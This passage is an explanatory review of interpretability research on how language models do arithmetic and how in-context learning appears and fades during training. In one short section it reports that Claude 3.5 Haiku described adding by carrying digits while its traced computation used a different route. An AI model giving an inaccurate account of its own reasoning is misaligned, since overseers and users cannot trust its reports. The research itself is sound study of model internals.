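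**Did the model use another mechanism earlier in training?** At each checkpoint, they took 50 correctly answered problems per operation and switched off 5, 10 or 25 neurons per layer whose rules fit the problem. Accuracy fell much more than when they switched off randomly chosen labelled neurons. With 25 neurons per layer removed, it was close to zero at every checkpoint. If separately stored memorised answers had been enough to solve these problems on their own, some accuracy should have remained.

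These results are evidence against one mechanism replacing another in the period that Nikankin and colleagues examined. They fit the overlapping-waves picture at the level of individual neurons, since some partial rules gain influence while others lose it and many are present throughout. The fit is weaker at the level of strategies, because the model used the same kind of method from the first checkpoint to the last, and its rules add together on every problem, whereas children use one strategy at a time. It is also unclear whether the rules that faded stopped affecting the answer, since a neuron loses its label when fewer than 60% of its problems match and may still have an influence after that.

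### What the checkpoints leave out

Step 23,000 is 16% of the way through training, and Pythia's developers released many earlier checkpoints. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) reports 154 for each model size, beginning with the random starting weights. Nikankin and colleagues use 13 of them, so their results would miss any method that came and went before step 23,000, or that lasted only a few thousand steps between two checkpoints. They started at the first checkpoint with good performance, which excludes any earlier method that gave mostly wrong answers, as a crude first strategy would be expected to.

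Even the fully trained Pythia model is poor at arithmetic. It correctly answers 30% of additions, 4% of subtractions, 27% of multiplications and 75% of divisions, and the division figure overstates its ability because half of those problems have the answer 0. The ablation tests cover only the problems it gets right, so they can't show what produces its answers to the other 70% of additions, which may well come from a different mechanism.

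Work on another task shows how much can happen early in training. Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, studied questions such as whether France or Brazil is larger. At each checkpoint they predicted the model's choices from three features: which name had appeared more often in the training text, which came first in the question, and which was the correct answer. They then measured how much worse the prediction became without each feature.

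In small models of 163 million parameters, trained on ordinary text with 0.1% comparison sentences added, the more frequent name was at first the best predictor of the models' answers. Its influence peaked at step 200 and had faded by step 1,000. A preference for one position in the question came next, and the correct answer began to influence what the models chose around step 2,500. The same order appeared in the OLMo-2 models with 13 and 32 billion parameters, while those with 1 and 7 billion kept the position preference and never learned the task.

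The early preference for frequent names looked weak in the first public OLMo-2 checkpoint, which was saved several billion tokens into training. Chan and colleagues suspected that they had missed its peak, so they repeated the first 1,000 training steps for the smallest model. Frequency was the strongest predictor within 200 steps for most of their nine comparison tasks. A similarly brief early strategy in Pythia's arithmetic would have appeared and disappeared well before step 23,000.

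Chan and colleagues found that the preference for frequent names shrank without disappearing, although the order of the three strategies looks like a series of replacements. Late in training, the small models were still more accurate when the correct answer was also the more common name. This is weaker evidence that the preference survived than it seems, because larger countries tend to be mentioned more often, so these pairs may also have the biggest differences in size, which would make them easier. The analysis also uses only the models' answers, so it does not show what happened to the circuit behind the old preference.

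### Which problems should go wrong

If a model adds up the effects of many partial rules, it should make mistakes when the rules that fit a problem do not give the right answer enough combined support. Its wrong answers should also satisfy most of the same rules, so in the worked example, 244 or 259 would be a more likely error than 37.

Nikankin and colleagues tested two explanations for errors in Llama3-8B, which gets 97% of additions but only 84% of multiplications right. They compared 50 problems that the model solved with 50 that it failed. The first explanation was that too few neurons apply to the difficult problems, but the failed problems had more matching neurons on average. The second was that the matching neurons add too little to the correct answer's logit, and their total contribution was slightly lower on the failed problems. This result fits the paper's account but is not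 a strong test of it, because any mechanism that produces the correct answer's logit will tend to produce a lower one when the model is wrong.

*The Lookahead Limitation* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2025) makes a more exact prediction. It studies Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B, which write a sum one digit at a time from the left and so must allow for carries they have not yet worked out. The paper proposes that the models look only one digit ahead. This is enough to get the first digit of 147 + 293, because the middle digits, 4 and 9, add to 13 and produce a carry. In 147 + 255 the middle digits add to 9, so whether they produce a carry depends on the last digits. A model that looks only one digit ahead would have to guess, and would get the first digit right half the time.

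If the models use this rule, their errors should cluster on sums whose middle digits add up to 9, whether or not a carry comes in. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann tested this with five sets of 100 sums, and both models had trouble with the first digit on exactly the two sets in which the middle digits made 9. They also predicted an overall accuracy of 97.4% on the first digit, since 9 is one of 19 possible totals for the middle digits and the rule fails on half of those sums. Measured accuracy was 97.1% for Gemma and 94.6% for Mistral without a worked example in the prompt, and 98.0% and 97.5% with one.

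The close match with 97.4% is partly luck. The calculation treats every total from 0 to 18 as equally likely, but 9 is the most common total of two random digits, arising from 10 of the 100 possible pairs. Correcting for this lowers the predicted accuracy to 95%, which fits Mistral's result without an example very well and the other three results less well. The clustering of errors is therefore better evidence than the overall score. It also supports a more specific mechanism than a loose collection of rules, because one shortcut about carries accounts for errors across many different sums.

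### Many rules or one procedure?

The labels describe neurons one at a time, and a single procedure can look like many rules when a researcher examines its parts separately. In modular addition, for example, the single-frequency neurons that He, Wang and colleagues found carry out one formula together, but sorting them would have produced a list of repeating patterns much like the remainder rules.

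Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, argue that something similar may be true of language models. They looked for neurons whose activations depend on one column of a sum, such as the units, and found separate groups for units, tens and hundreds in Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B and OLMo 2 7B. To test the units group, they ran a model on 347 + 231 = 578 and inserted that group's activations from 261 + 512 = 773. If the group controls only the last digit, the answer should become 573. In Llama 3 8B, swapping a group produced the intended answer on 51% of additions for units, 33% for tens and 68.5% for hundreds.

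On this view, the partial rules apply to individual digit columns. For example, a neuron that responds to results with a remainder of 4 when divided by 5 is responding to a last digit of 4 or 9, and one that responds to results from 900 to 999 is responding to a first digit of 9. Baeumel and colleagues inspected the 20 most column-specific neurons in each group and layer and found many of the same patterns as Nikankin and colleagues, usually in the expected group. They describe this inspection as preliminary.

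Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found in *Convergent Evolution* that the starting values for number tokens repeat with periods of 2, 5 and 10 in a wide range of models, including Llama-4, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-OSS. A number's place in each of these cycles depends only on its last digit. Remainder rules could use these values in newer and much larger models than those Nikankin and colleagues studied, but Fu and colleagues did not test whether the models add this way. They also warn that a simple classifier cannot always read the remainder from a repeating pattern in a network.

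Some neurons do not fit the columns. Nikankin and colleagues found one in subtraction that responds to results divisible by 8 and one in multiplication that responds to multiples of 13, which no single digit can identify. The column groups for addition also average about 60% of a layer's neurons in Llama 3 8B, so swapping them is an imprecise test. Nikankin and colleagues needed only 1.5% of the neurons to reproduce most of the model's performance. In Llama 3 70B, swaps gave the intended answer on at most a third of problems, so the separation between columns may be less clean in larger models.

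How a model handles carries is the clearest test of whether it adds the columns in a single procedure, as children learn to do at school. Baeumel and colleagues took the units-column activations from 347 + 415, where 7 and 5 make 12, and inserted them into the run on 347 + 231, which equals 578. A complete procedure would carry the 1 and give 582, but the model's probability shifted mainly towards 572, which has the new last digit and no carry. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) reports that by layer 19, simple classifiers could detect carries in every column of three-digit sums with nearly perfect accuracy. Such networks therefore contain information about carries, but the units-column group does not seem to pass the carry on. These results suggest that partly independent parts of the model each determine some of the answer, and a further mechanism may handle carries.

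The two descriptions therefore overlap more than their names suggest, and which one is right affects how to interpret Pythia's training. If the partial rules are independent, their gradual arrival and departure is a shifting mixture of mechanisms. If they are parts of a column-by-column procedure, the same curves could reflect a single mechanism being assembled and tidied up. Counting labelled neurons at each checkpoint cannot distinguish these possibilities, but repeating the column swaps there could, because it would show whether each column's neurons begin working as a group all at once or are added one by one.

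## Approximate and exact pathways for one sum in a language model

Labelling neurons one at a time can't show how they work together, so Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) traced a single sum, 36 + 59, through a model from question to answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, they report that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model Anthropic released in October 2024, uses one pathway to estimate the size of the answer and another to work out its last digit.

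### Building an attribution graph

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to label. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) therefore trained a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the model's MLP layers using units that are easier to interpret, called features. The training penalised mismatches with the MLPs' real outputs and the use of many features at once. The version for Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on an average token.

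For each prompt, the researchers then build a copy of the model in which features replace the MLPs. They fix the attention weights and the rescaling factors at their values from the original run, and they add an error term wherever the features fall short. On that prompt the copy gives exactly the same output as the model, and the input to each feature is a simple sum:

input to feature *t* = sum over all sources *s* of (activity of *s*) × (weight from *s* to *t*)

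A feature's input comes from earlier features, the prompt's tokens and the error terms. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a feature for "the sum ends in 5" receives input from a feature with activity 4 and weight 0.5, from another with activity 3 and weight −0.1, and from an error term of 0.2. Its input is 2.0 − 0.3 + 0.2 = 1.9. In the attribution graph, each feature is a node and each of these terms is an arrow, so the arrow of strength 2.0 shows that most of the input came from the first feature.

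A full graph can have millions of arrows, so an algorithm removes the nodes and arrows that matter least to the output. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%. The researchers then group similar features by hand. Because the graph describes the copy, they test it by changing the same features in the real model.

### Two routes to 95

To label the features for addition, Lindsey and colleagues recorded each one's activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. On 36 + 59, the approximate pathway has features for adding a number near 57, then for adding a number near 36 to one near 60, and then for a sum near 92. The last-digit pathway has features for a number ending in 9, then for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, and then for a sum ending in 5. Ameisen and colleagues also describe a pathway of intermediate precision.

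Neither pathway determines the answer alone. An estimate near 92 leaves several candidates, and a last digit of 5 leaves ten numbers below 100. But if the estimate limits the answer to ten consecutive numbers, say 88 to 97, only 95 ends in 5. The estimate also makes carrying unnecessary. A column method adds the tens digits of 36 and 59 to get 80 and must carry 1 to reach 90, whereas an estimate of the whole sum is already in the right range.

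The features that combine a 6 with a 9 act as a lookup table for single-digit sums. Ameisen and colleagues explain why the model needs this intermediate step. A feature turns on when its total input passes a threshold. Suppose each operand contributed separately to that input, and one feature turned on for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. Together, 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 use the same four contributions, so at least one of them would also pass the threshold. A feature for "the sum is 5" would then turn on for a sum of 4 or 6 as well. The model therefore needs one layer of features for particular pairs and another to group pairs with the same sum.

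### Suppressing one pathway at a time

Ameisen and colleagues tested the graph by setting groups of features to the negative of their normal values in Haiku.

| Features suppressed | Result |
|---|---|
| First number ends in 6 | Answer becomes 98 |
| Second number ends in 9 | Answer becomes 91 |
| Adding a 6 to a 9 | Answers spread over a range of about 5 |
| Sum ends in 95 | Answers spread over a wider range |
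| Size of either number | The features for the size of the sum weaken, but the last-digit pathway stays intact |

Suppressing the last-digit features of either number weakened the rest of the last-digit pathway but left most of the size pathway unchanged. The resulting answers, 98 and 91, have the correct tens digit but the wrong last digit, as the two-pathway account predicts. The model would also get 98 by adding 9 to 9 in the last column. By the same reasoning, suppressing the 9 should give 92, because 6 + 6 = 12, but the model answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading too much into the exact digits.

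The feature for adding a 6 to a 9 is also active in academic citations, for example when the model predicts the publication year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year before the journal's founding was 1959, so the model adds 36 to 59 and predicts 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced this feature with one for adding a 9 to a 9, the prediction changed to 1998. The original feature is also active in a table of astronomical measurements, where the model predicts that a period of 38 to 39 minutes starting at minute 6 ends at minute 45. This is good evidence that the last-digit pathway is a reusable part of the model rather than something particular to prompts that look like arithmetic.

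The graphs are limited as evidence. Lindsey and colleagues report that the graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts the team tried, and that the published examples are successes. Because the method fixes attention, a graph can't show why the model moved information from one token to another. Ameisen and colleagues compared the effects of changing features in the copy with the effects in their smaller 18-layer research model. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction), but the differences grew considerably over further layers. Some of the agreement between graph and model is automatic, because the procedure holds the changed layers fixed while it applies a change. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the final answer, and several such changes support the two-pathway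 account.

### What the model says it did

Lindsey and colleagues also asked Haiku how it had got 95. It replied that it had added the ones to get 15, "carried the 1", and added the tens. They traced the answer 95 in this conversation and found the same features as before, including the estimate of the sum's size, rather than the column method Haiku had described. Haiku's explanation was right about adding 6 and 9 but wrong about the tens.

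They suggest that the model learns to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but learns to add without needing to describe its method. In Siegler's study, children's reports of their strategies agreed with their solution times, whereas Haiku's report does not match how it computes the answer, at least for this sum.

### Numbers on a helix

Other researchers began with how a model stores numbers. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B on the same 10,000 sums, which the models got right 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% of the time. They found that the stored values for a number *a* fit a combination of nine quantities:

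*a*, and then cos(2π*a*/*T*) and sin(2π*a*/*T*) for *T* = 2, 5, 10 and 100

The cosines and sines place the number on four circles, and the first term moves it along a line as the number grows. The result is shaped like a coiled spring, which Kantamneni and Tegmark call a helix. They propose that the models add by a version of the clock procedure from modular addition, rotating the helix for *a* by the angles for *b*. The angles for 36 + 59 are as follows.

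| Period | Angle of 36 | Angle of 59 | Sum, without full turns | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | Odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | Multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | Ends in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | 95, up to multiples of 100 |

Without noise, the circle of period 100 could identify any sum below 100 by itself, but neighbouring numbers are only 3.6 degrees apart on it, so a little noise can turn 95 into 94 or 97. The circles with shorter periods separate neighbours clearly but don't distinguish 95 from 85. The next table scores each candidate using one cosine per circle, as in modular addition, with equal weight on each circle.

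| Period | 95 | 94 or 96 | 90 or 100 | 85 or 105 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.81 | −1.00 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.81 |
| Total | 4.00 | 1.12 | −0.05 | 3.81 |

The strongest wrong answers are exactly 10 away from the correct sum, and GPT-J's mistakes follow this pattern, with 45.7% of them 10 too low and 27.9% 10 too high. If failed carries caused these errors, answers that were 10 too low should be more common when the last digits add up to 10 or more, but Kantamneni and Tegmark found no significant difference. They attribute the errors to the step that turns the helix into logits, which also slightly favours smaller numbers.

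Their fits explain much of the model's behaviour but not all of it:

- When they patched the first number's values into GPT-J's run on a sum with a different first number, the real values raised the correct answer's logit by 8.34 at the best layer, and the fitted helix raised it by 7.21, or 86% as much. A curve with the same number of adjustable terms but no circles managed 3.09.
- Patching 20 of the 448 attention heads had 83.9% of the effect of patching all of them. Most of these heads carry the two numbers' helices to the end of the prompt.
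- Eleven of the 28 MLP layers gave 95% of the effect of all 28. Layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and layers 19 to 27 convert it into an answer.
- About 1% of the neurons were enough to solve 80% of the problems. When the researchers replaced these neurons' inputs with fitted waves, the model kept about 75% of the performance it had with the real inputs.

Kantamneni and Tegmark show the two numbers' helices going in and the sum's helix coming out, but they could not isolate the central step, the computation that turns the first two into the third. The helix fit did worse than a general-purpose fit of the same size on division by 5 and multiplication by 1.5, so the models must store other information about numbers.

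*Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) suggests that one of these models, Llama-3.1-8B, reuses its method of adding when it handles hours, days and months. Llama first adds in ordinary base 10 and then converts the result, rather than adding months directly on a 12-step circle as the small modular networks do. For six months after August, that would mean computing 8 + 6 = 14 and then converting 14 to 2, for February. The study isolated 28 neurons that write to waves of different periods, but it covers only one model and three kinds of cycle.

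### Slow waves for size, fast waves for remainders

The division between approximate and exact work had already appeared in GPT-2-XL, an older model with 1.5 billion parameters. In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) gave it extra training on sums of numbers up to 260, after which it got 99.74% of unseen sums right. They then converted the values in each layer into a provisional answer. Between layers 20 and 30 of 48, this answer was rarely exactly right but was often within 10 of the correct sum.

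Zhou and colleagues split the logits for the possible answers into waves. Long waves, which repeat rarely across the number line, raise the logits of all numbers near the right answer. Short waves, mainly with periods of 2, 2.5, 5 and 10, raise the logits of numbers with the right remainder when divided by the wave's period. For 15 + 93, the five strongest waves were enough to pick out 108.

To test what each kind of wave does, they filtered waves out of the outputs of the MLP and attention layers. Removing the short waves from the MLP outputs did no harm, and neither did removing the long waves from the attention outputs. They conclude that the MLPs mainly estimate size and that attention mainly computes remainders. In GPT-J, however, Kantamneni and Tegmark find that the MLPs do most of the adding and attention mostly moves the numbers to where they are added. The extra training could have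 changed what each part does, which may explain some of the difference. The evidence that there are two kinds of wave is therefore stronger than the evidence about which part produces each one.

### The same computation at different scales

These accounts describe similar processes with different units.

| Work | Unit of description | What gives the size | What gives the exact number |
|---|---|---|---|
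| Nikankin and colleagues | Neurons | Ranges | Remainders and digit patterns |
| Ameisen and colleagues | Trained features | Features for approximate sums | Last-digit lookup features |
| Zhou and colleagues | Waves in the logits | Long periods | Periods 2, 2.5, 5 and 10 |
| Kantamneni and Tegmark | Directions in the residual stream | The line and period 100 | Periods 2, 5 and 10 |

A neuron that applies a threshold to a wave can look as if it follows a rule. For example, suppose a neuron turns on when a wave of period 100, with its peak at 95, is above 0.95. For sums below 100, it responds to results of 90 or more, so Nikankin and colleagues' method would label it a range neuron. If the wave had period 10, the same peak and a threshold of 0.9, the neuron would respond only to results ending in 5. Many of the partial rules could therefore be how individual neurons read a helix. Ameisen and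 colleagues see their features as high- and low-precision versions of the clock procedure, although some, such as those for sums that start with particular digits, have no simple description as waves.

The two accounts still disagree about how a model represents the full sum. In the clock account, the middle layers hold a single code for the whole sum, and later layers read the answer from it. In the many-rules account, the answer emerges only when the effects of separate neurons add up. GPT-J fits the clock account well, since at some layers a nine-term helix for the sum reproduced the model's behaviour better than a general-purpose fit with 27 terms. The helix fits less well in Llama3.1-8B, and Kantamneni and Tegmark think that this model probably uses additional methods. In Haiku, Ameisen and colleagues found almost no features for the full answer until the last layers. The models may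 differ, in which case each account could be right about the model it describes best.

Long sums require more than short ones because the model writes the answer in several pieces. *Close enough?* (2026) describes work by Wen and colleagues on sums of about ten digits, where errors tend to be off by one. In their model, noise pushes a hidden carry signal over the boundary between two digits. The errors of 10 in GPT-J's short sums and the errors of one in long sums may both arise when an exact digit depends on an approximate quantity.

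### When the number codes form

Fu and colleagues tracked how a 300-million-parameter transformer represented numbers as it trained on ordinary text. They measured the strength of the waves with periods 2, 5 and 10 in these representations, and how accurately a simple classifier could read from them a number's remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10. Both measures rose smoothly from the start of training, without the sudden jump seen in grokking.

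Fu and colleagues warn that a network can have such waves without a classifier being able to read remainders from it. Even the raw frequencies of numbers in the training text contain these waves. An LSTM, an older type of network, had stronger waves of period 10 than the transformer, but the classifier could read remainders from it no better than chance. Kantamneni and Tegmark's results are less open to this objection because they inserted their fitted codes into the models and measured the effect on the answers.

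Language models seem to learn useful number codes from text, and these codes then help with arithmetic. Fu and colleagues trained one model on normal text and another on text with every number replaced at random, then trained both on addition. Both models' number codes contained the waves, but remainders could be read only from the first model's codes, and that model learned six- and nine-digit addition much faster. Zhou and colleagues found that a model with GPT-2-XL's architecture, trained on sums from random starting weights, used only long waves and was less accurate. Giving it number codes from a model trained on text raised its test accuracy to 100%.

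Training on addition alone can produce remainder codes if the task requires them. Fu and colleagues trained models on nine-digit sums. The models write the answer in blocks of three digits, and computing each block amounts to addition modulo 1,000. All of these models developed the same waves and readable remainders. On three-digit sums, where the answer is one token, the codes varied between runs. With the AdamW optimiser, one run grokked and another never generalised.

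These experiments suggest that remainder codes form gradually from text and that the model later uses them to add exactly. They don't show when the pathways form, because Fu and colleagues tracked the codes for numbers, not the circuits that combine them. A direct test would repeat the suppression experiments on a series of training checkpoints.

### Division of labour and rivalry

Two mechanisms are complementary if each supplies part of an answer, and they compete if each could produce the whole answer by itself. In the invented network that compares two numbers, the leading-digit and whole-value circuits compete, since either can output "left" or "right" without the other. The memorising and generalising circuits in modular addition compete on the training examples. Haiku's pathways for size and last digit are complementary.

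Removing one mechanism can show whether two mechanisms are rivals, each able to produce the answer alone, or parts of one computation. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed part of the last-digit pathway, Haiku answered 98, which is close to the correct answer of 95. If the size pathway had been a rival, Haiku would still have answered 95, just as a child who has forgotten that 3 + 9 is 12 can still get 12 by counting.

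Only rival mechanisms resemble the strategies that Siegler studied, each of which solves a share of the problems that changes over time. The pathways for a sum's size and last digit don't divide the problems between them, because the model uses both on every sum, and losing either would make the answers worse. They are more like the two steps of decomposing 3 + 9 into 3 + 10 − 1, which belong to a single strategy.

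Whether a pathway is part of a combined method or a rival to it depends partly on precision. The circle of period 100 in GPT-J contains enough information to give 95 on its own, but its neighbouring positions are too close together to be reliable. With less noise, the size pathway could compete with the combined method. Haiku may also have an alternative to its internal method of adding, because it could reach 95 by writing out the column method it described, step by step. Lindsey and colleagues did not test this.

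Lindsey and colleagues describe something closer to competition in another task. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Haiku uses features for Dallas, then Texas, then Austin, but it also has a shortcut that skips the state. When they replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered Sacramento, so the two-step route outweighed the shortcut. Either route could produce Austin, but the model uses both at once, whereas a child uses one strategy at a time.

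Even when two pathways divide the work, a model's answers during training can look like a change of strategy. Suppose the size pathway develops first. The model would answer 36 + 59 with numbers such as 93 or 96, as a child who estimates might, and would become exact only when the last-digit pathway started to work. Someone who saw only the answers might conclude that calculation had replaced estimation, but the model would still be using the estimate to choose between 85, 95 and 105.

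## In-context learning that appears and then fades

Haiku's pathways for size and last digit each supply part of an answer, but in-context learning and in-weights learning can compete, because on some tasks either one can produce the whole answer. In-context learning uses information in the current input, and in-weights learning uses associations that training has stored in the weights. For example, a model can continue the invented prompt "dax 4 wug 7 dax" with 4 by copying the number that followed "dax" earlier. If its training text always paired "dax" with 4, it can also give 4 from memory, even when the prompt contains only "dax".

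### The induction circuit

An attention head sets its weights by comparing a query, computed from the current token, with a key computed from each token it can read. It gives the most weight to the tokens whose keys match the query best and passes on a third quantity, the value, from those tokens. A head "attends to" a token when it gives that token a large weight.

The copying in the example takes two layers. In the first, a previous-token head attends from each token to the one before it and adds information about that earlier token to the current token's record, so the record for 4 includes the fact that "dax" came before it. In the second, an induction head at the final "dax" produces a query that matches tokens preceded by "dax", so it attends to 4 and copies it to the output. The circuit works for pairs that never occurred in training because it depends only on a repetition within the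 prompt.

### Which data favour which strategy

Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022), in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, trained 12-layer transformers to label handwritten characters. Each training sequence contained eight labelled images, then a query image for the network to label. Every character kept the same label throughout training, so the network could memorise the labels. In "bursty" sequences, three of the eight labelled images showed the same character as the query, so the network could also copy the label from the context.

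Separate tests measured the two strategies. The in-context test used new characters and gave them the labels 0 and 1 at random in each sequence, so the model could get the answer only from the context. In the in-weights test, the query's character did not appear among the eight labelled images, so the model had to recall its label from training.

In-context learning grew stronger, and in-weights learning weaker, when the researchers increased the share of bursty sequences, the number of characters, or the variety among the drawings of each character. The effect of variety surprised them because variety makes the task harder, but it hindered memorising more than copying.

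At first no network was good at both memorising characters and labelling new ones from the context. The researchers then sampled the characters from a Zipf distribution, in which the frequency of the character ranked *x* is proportional to 1/*x*^α. With α = 1 and 1,600 characters, the ten most common make up about 37% of images, and the most common appears 1,600 times as often as the rarest. Networks trained on this distribution memorised the common characters and could still label new ones from the context. Children likewise retrieve the answers to easy sums from memory and count to solve harder ones.

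The combination may not last. Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, trained similar networks for up to 50 million steps, compared with 500,000 in the 2022 experiments. Every training sequence was bursty, so the networks could have answered all of them by in-context learning. But accuracy on the in-context test rose to a peak and then slowly declined, while the training loss kept falling. Deeper networks lost the ability at about the same rate. Training on more characters, or with a moderate Zipf distribution, only delayed the decline.

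This is grokking in reverse, since the network moves from a more general solution to a less general one. Weight decay again favoured the general solution. With enough of it, in-context learning lasted throughout training, and in-weights learning declined instead. The researchers conclude that the in-context circuit has the smaller norm. They also suspect that the two circuits compete for room in the residual stream, because networks with a wider stream lost in-context learning more slowly.

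### Four tests for a two-layer network

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) studied the mechanism behind this effect in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*. They reproduced the effect in a network with two layers of eight attention heads each and no MLPs. They made 12,800 character classes, each with 20 drawings, by flipping and rotating the original drawings. Each sequence had only two labelled images before the query, and one of them always showed the same character as the query, usually in a different drawing.

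The diagnostic test sets distinguish between strategies that give the same answers on the training data. In the table, X, Y and Z are characters whose training labels are 24, 25 and 26, and the query is always X.

| Test | Labelled images in the context | Copying X's label from the context gives | Remembering X's label gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | X 24, Y 25 | 24 | 24 |
| In-context | X 0, Y 1 | 0 | 24, which is not in the context |
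| In-weights | Y 25, Z 26 | Nothing, since X is absent | 24, which is not in the context |
| Hybrid | Y 24, Z 26 | Nothing, since X is absent | 24 |
| Flip | X 25, Y 24 | 25 | 24 |

The flip test is the most useful for tracking the balance between copying and remembering, because the two strategies pick different labels from the context. The researchers count the copied label as correct, so a network that always copies scores 100% and one that always uses the remembered label scores 0%.

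In-context learning appeared first and dominated the flip test. From about 3 million to 20 million training sequences, the network showed signs of both strategies, and its flip score fell gradually from near its peak towards zero. The two strategies therefore coexisted while their relative use shifted, as the overlapping-waves picture predicts. The flip score is an average over many sequences, so a score of 50% doesn't show whether the network is split between the two strategies on every character or copies for some characters and remembers for others.

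### The hybrid that wins

The winning strategy depended on the context, so it was not ordinary in-weights learning. When the correct label was missing from the context, the network almost never produced it. Even in a run 16 times as long, it gave the right label on 0.08% of such queries, compared with 0.008% for random guessing among all 12,800 labels. But when the context contained the correct label paired with the wrong character, the network picked it out of the two labels 98.7% of the time.

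Singh and colleagues call this context-constrained in-weights learning. The weights store which label belongs to each character, and the context limits the answer to the labels it contains. The network therefore chooses between 2 labels instead of 12,800.

In the last step, the second-layer heads at the query attend to the label that the character had in training, whichever image it now follows, and copy it to the output. The researchers tested this by forcing a single head to give more or less weight to the correct label, and accuracy rose with the weight.

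The first layer affects the output almost entirely through the second layer. Cutting its direct connection to the output lowered accuracy only from 98.7% to 98.5%, but removing its influence on the second layer's keys lowered accuracy to 57.5%, and removing its influence on the values lowered it to 59.3%. Guessing gives 50%. This dependence is puzzling because a one-layer network can learn the hybrid strategy.

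### Swapping layers between checkpoints

This happens because the hybrid strategy uses parts of the induction circuit. The flip sequence "X 25, Y 24, X" shows the difference between the two strategies.

| Step | In-context learning | Hybrid strategy |
|---|---|---|
| First-layer heads, at each label | Attend to the preceding image, so 25 is linked to X and 24 to Y | Attend to the label itself, so 25 is linked to Y and 24 to X, as in training |
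| Second-layer heads, at the final X | Attend to the label linked to X and copy it | Attend to the label linked to X and copy it |
| Answer | 25 | 24 |

On this account, the second layer does the same thing before and after the change of strategy, while the first layer switches from encoding which image a label follows to encoding which character the label usually goes with. Singh and colleagues could not directly verify what the first layer writes after the change, but the attention patterns fit this account, and transplants between checkpoints support the proposed roles of the two layers.

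The first transplant replaced every checkpoint's second layer, and the final weights that produce the logits, with those from the end of training. For checkpoints after the early flat stretch of training, the altered networks behaved almost exactly like the originals. A checkpoint from the height of in-context learning still copied labels from the context, although its new second layer came from a network that no longer did so. The reverse transplant combined the first layer from one checkpoint with the second layers of later ones, and the network's behaviour stopped changing. The shift between strategies therefore comes almost entirely from the first layer.

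These transplants are more reliable than transplants between separately trained networks because all the checkpoints come from one run. They are also stronger evidence than attention patterns alone, which show only where a head reads from.

### How the slower strategy helps the faster one

It is not obvious why in-context learning appears at all if the hybrid eventually replaces it. Singh and colleagues trained the same network on sequences whose labels changed every time, so that only in-context learning could work, and learning stalled for a long time. In-context learning thus emerged more easily on data where the network could also use the hybrid. When they repeated the training on changing labels with the second layer copied from the end of the ordinary run and frozen, in-context learning appeared quickly.

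That second layer had once been part of an induction circuit, so it may have retained what it learned then. To rule this out, the researchers trained a network on data that only the hybrid could solve, and transplanted second layers from its checkpoints. Layers taken after about 10 million to 32 million training sequences allowed in-context learning to form. Those from earlier checkpoints had not yet learned enough, and those from later checkpoints had probably become too specialised. Learning the hybrid therefore produces a second layer that in-context learning can use, but only for a limited period.

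The hybrid and in-context learning also compete. When the researchers moved the hybrid-only network to ordinary data early in its training, in-context learning appeared and then faded. When they moved it after the hybrid had fully formed, in-context learning never appeared. The researchers therefore borrow the word "coopetition", which describes rivals that also cooperate.

The hybrid doesn't need in-context learning to come first. When the researchers prevented first-layer heads from attending to the previous token, the hybrid formed on nearly the same schedule. To test whether an induction circuit happened to be present in the random starting weights, they identified the three first-layer heads most responsible for in-context learning, then restarted training from the same starting weights with those heads switched off. In-context learning still emerged, slightly later, using other heads.

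It is unclear how far the cooperation extends to larger networks. Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026), in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, trained transformers with 4 and 12 layers on a task that only in-context learning could solve, and all approached 100% accuracy within a million steps. The task had only two labels, which may have made it easier, but the result suggests that a larger network can form the circuit without help from a competing mechanism.

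### A loss function with shared parts

Singh and colleagues reduced their account to a small mathematical model with four quantities, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, which training adjusts towards true values *A*, *B*, *C* and *D*. In-context learning needs *a*, *b* and *c*, and the hybrid needs *d*, *b* and *c*. The shared quantities *b* and *c* stand for the second layer, and *a* and *d* stand for the two roles of the first. The loss is

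loss = (|*ABC* − *abc*|² + μ) × |*DBC* − *dbc*|² + α|*ad*|²

In the model each letter is a list of numbers, a product such as *abc* is the grid of every product of one entry from each list, and |…|² is the sum of the squared entries. The terms are easier to follow if every letter is a single number with a true value of 1. With μ and α both set to 0.1, as in the researchers' simulation, the loss becomes

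loss = ((1 − *abc*)² + 0.1) × (1 − *dbc*)² + 0.1 × (*ad*)²

The term (1 − *abc*)² is the error of in-context learning, and (1 − *dbc*)² is the error of the hybrid. The two errors are multiplied because either strategy can solve the training sequences, so the product is small when either error is small. Each strategy has several parts that must all be right. If *b* is 0, for example, changing *a* reduces neither error, so learning starts slowly.

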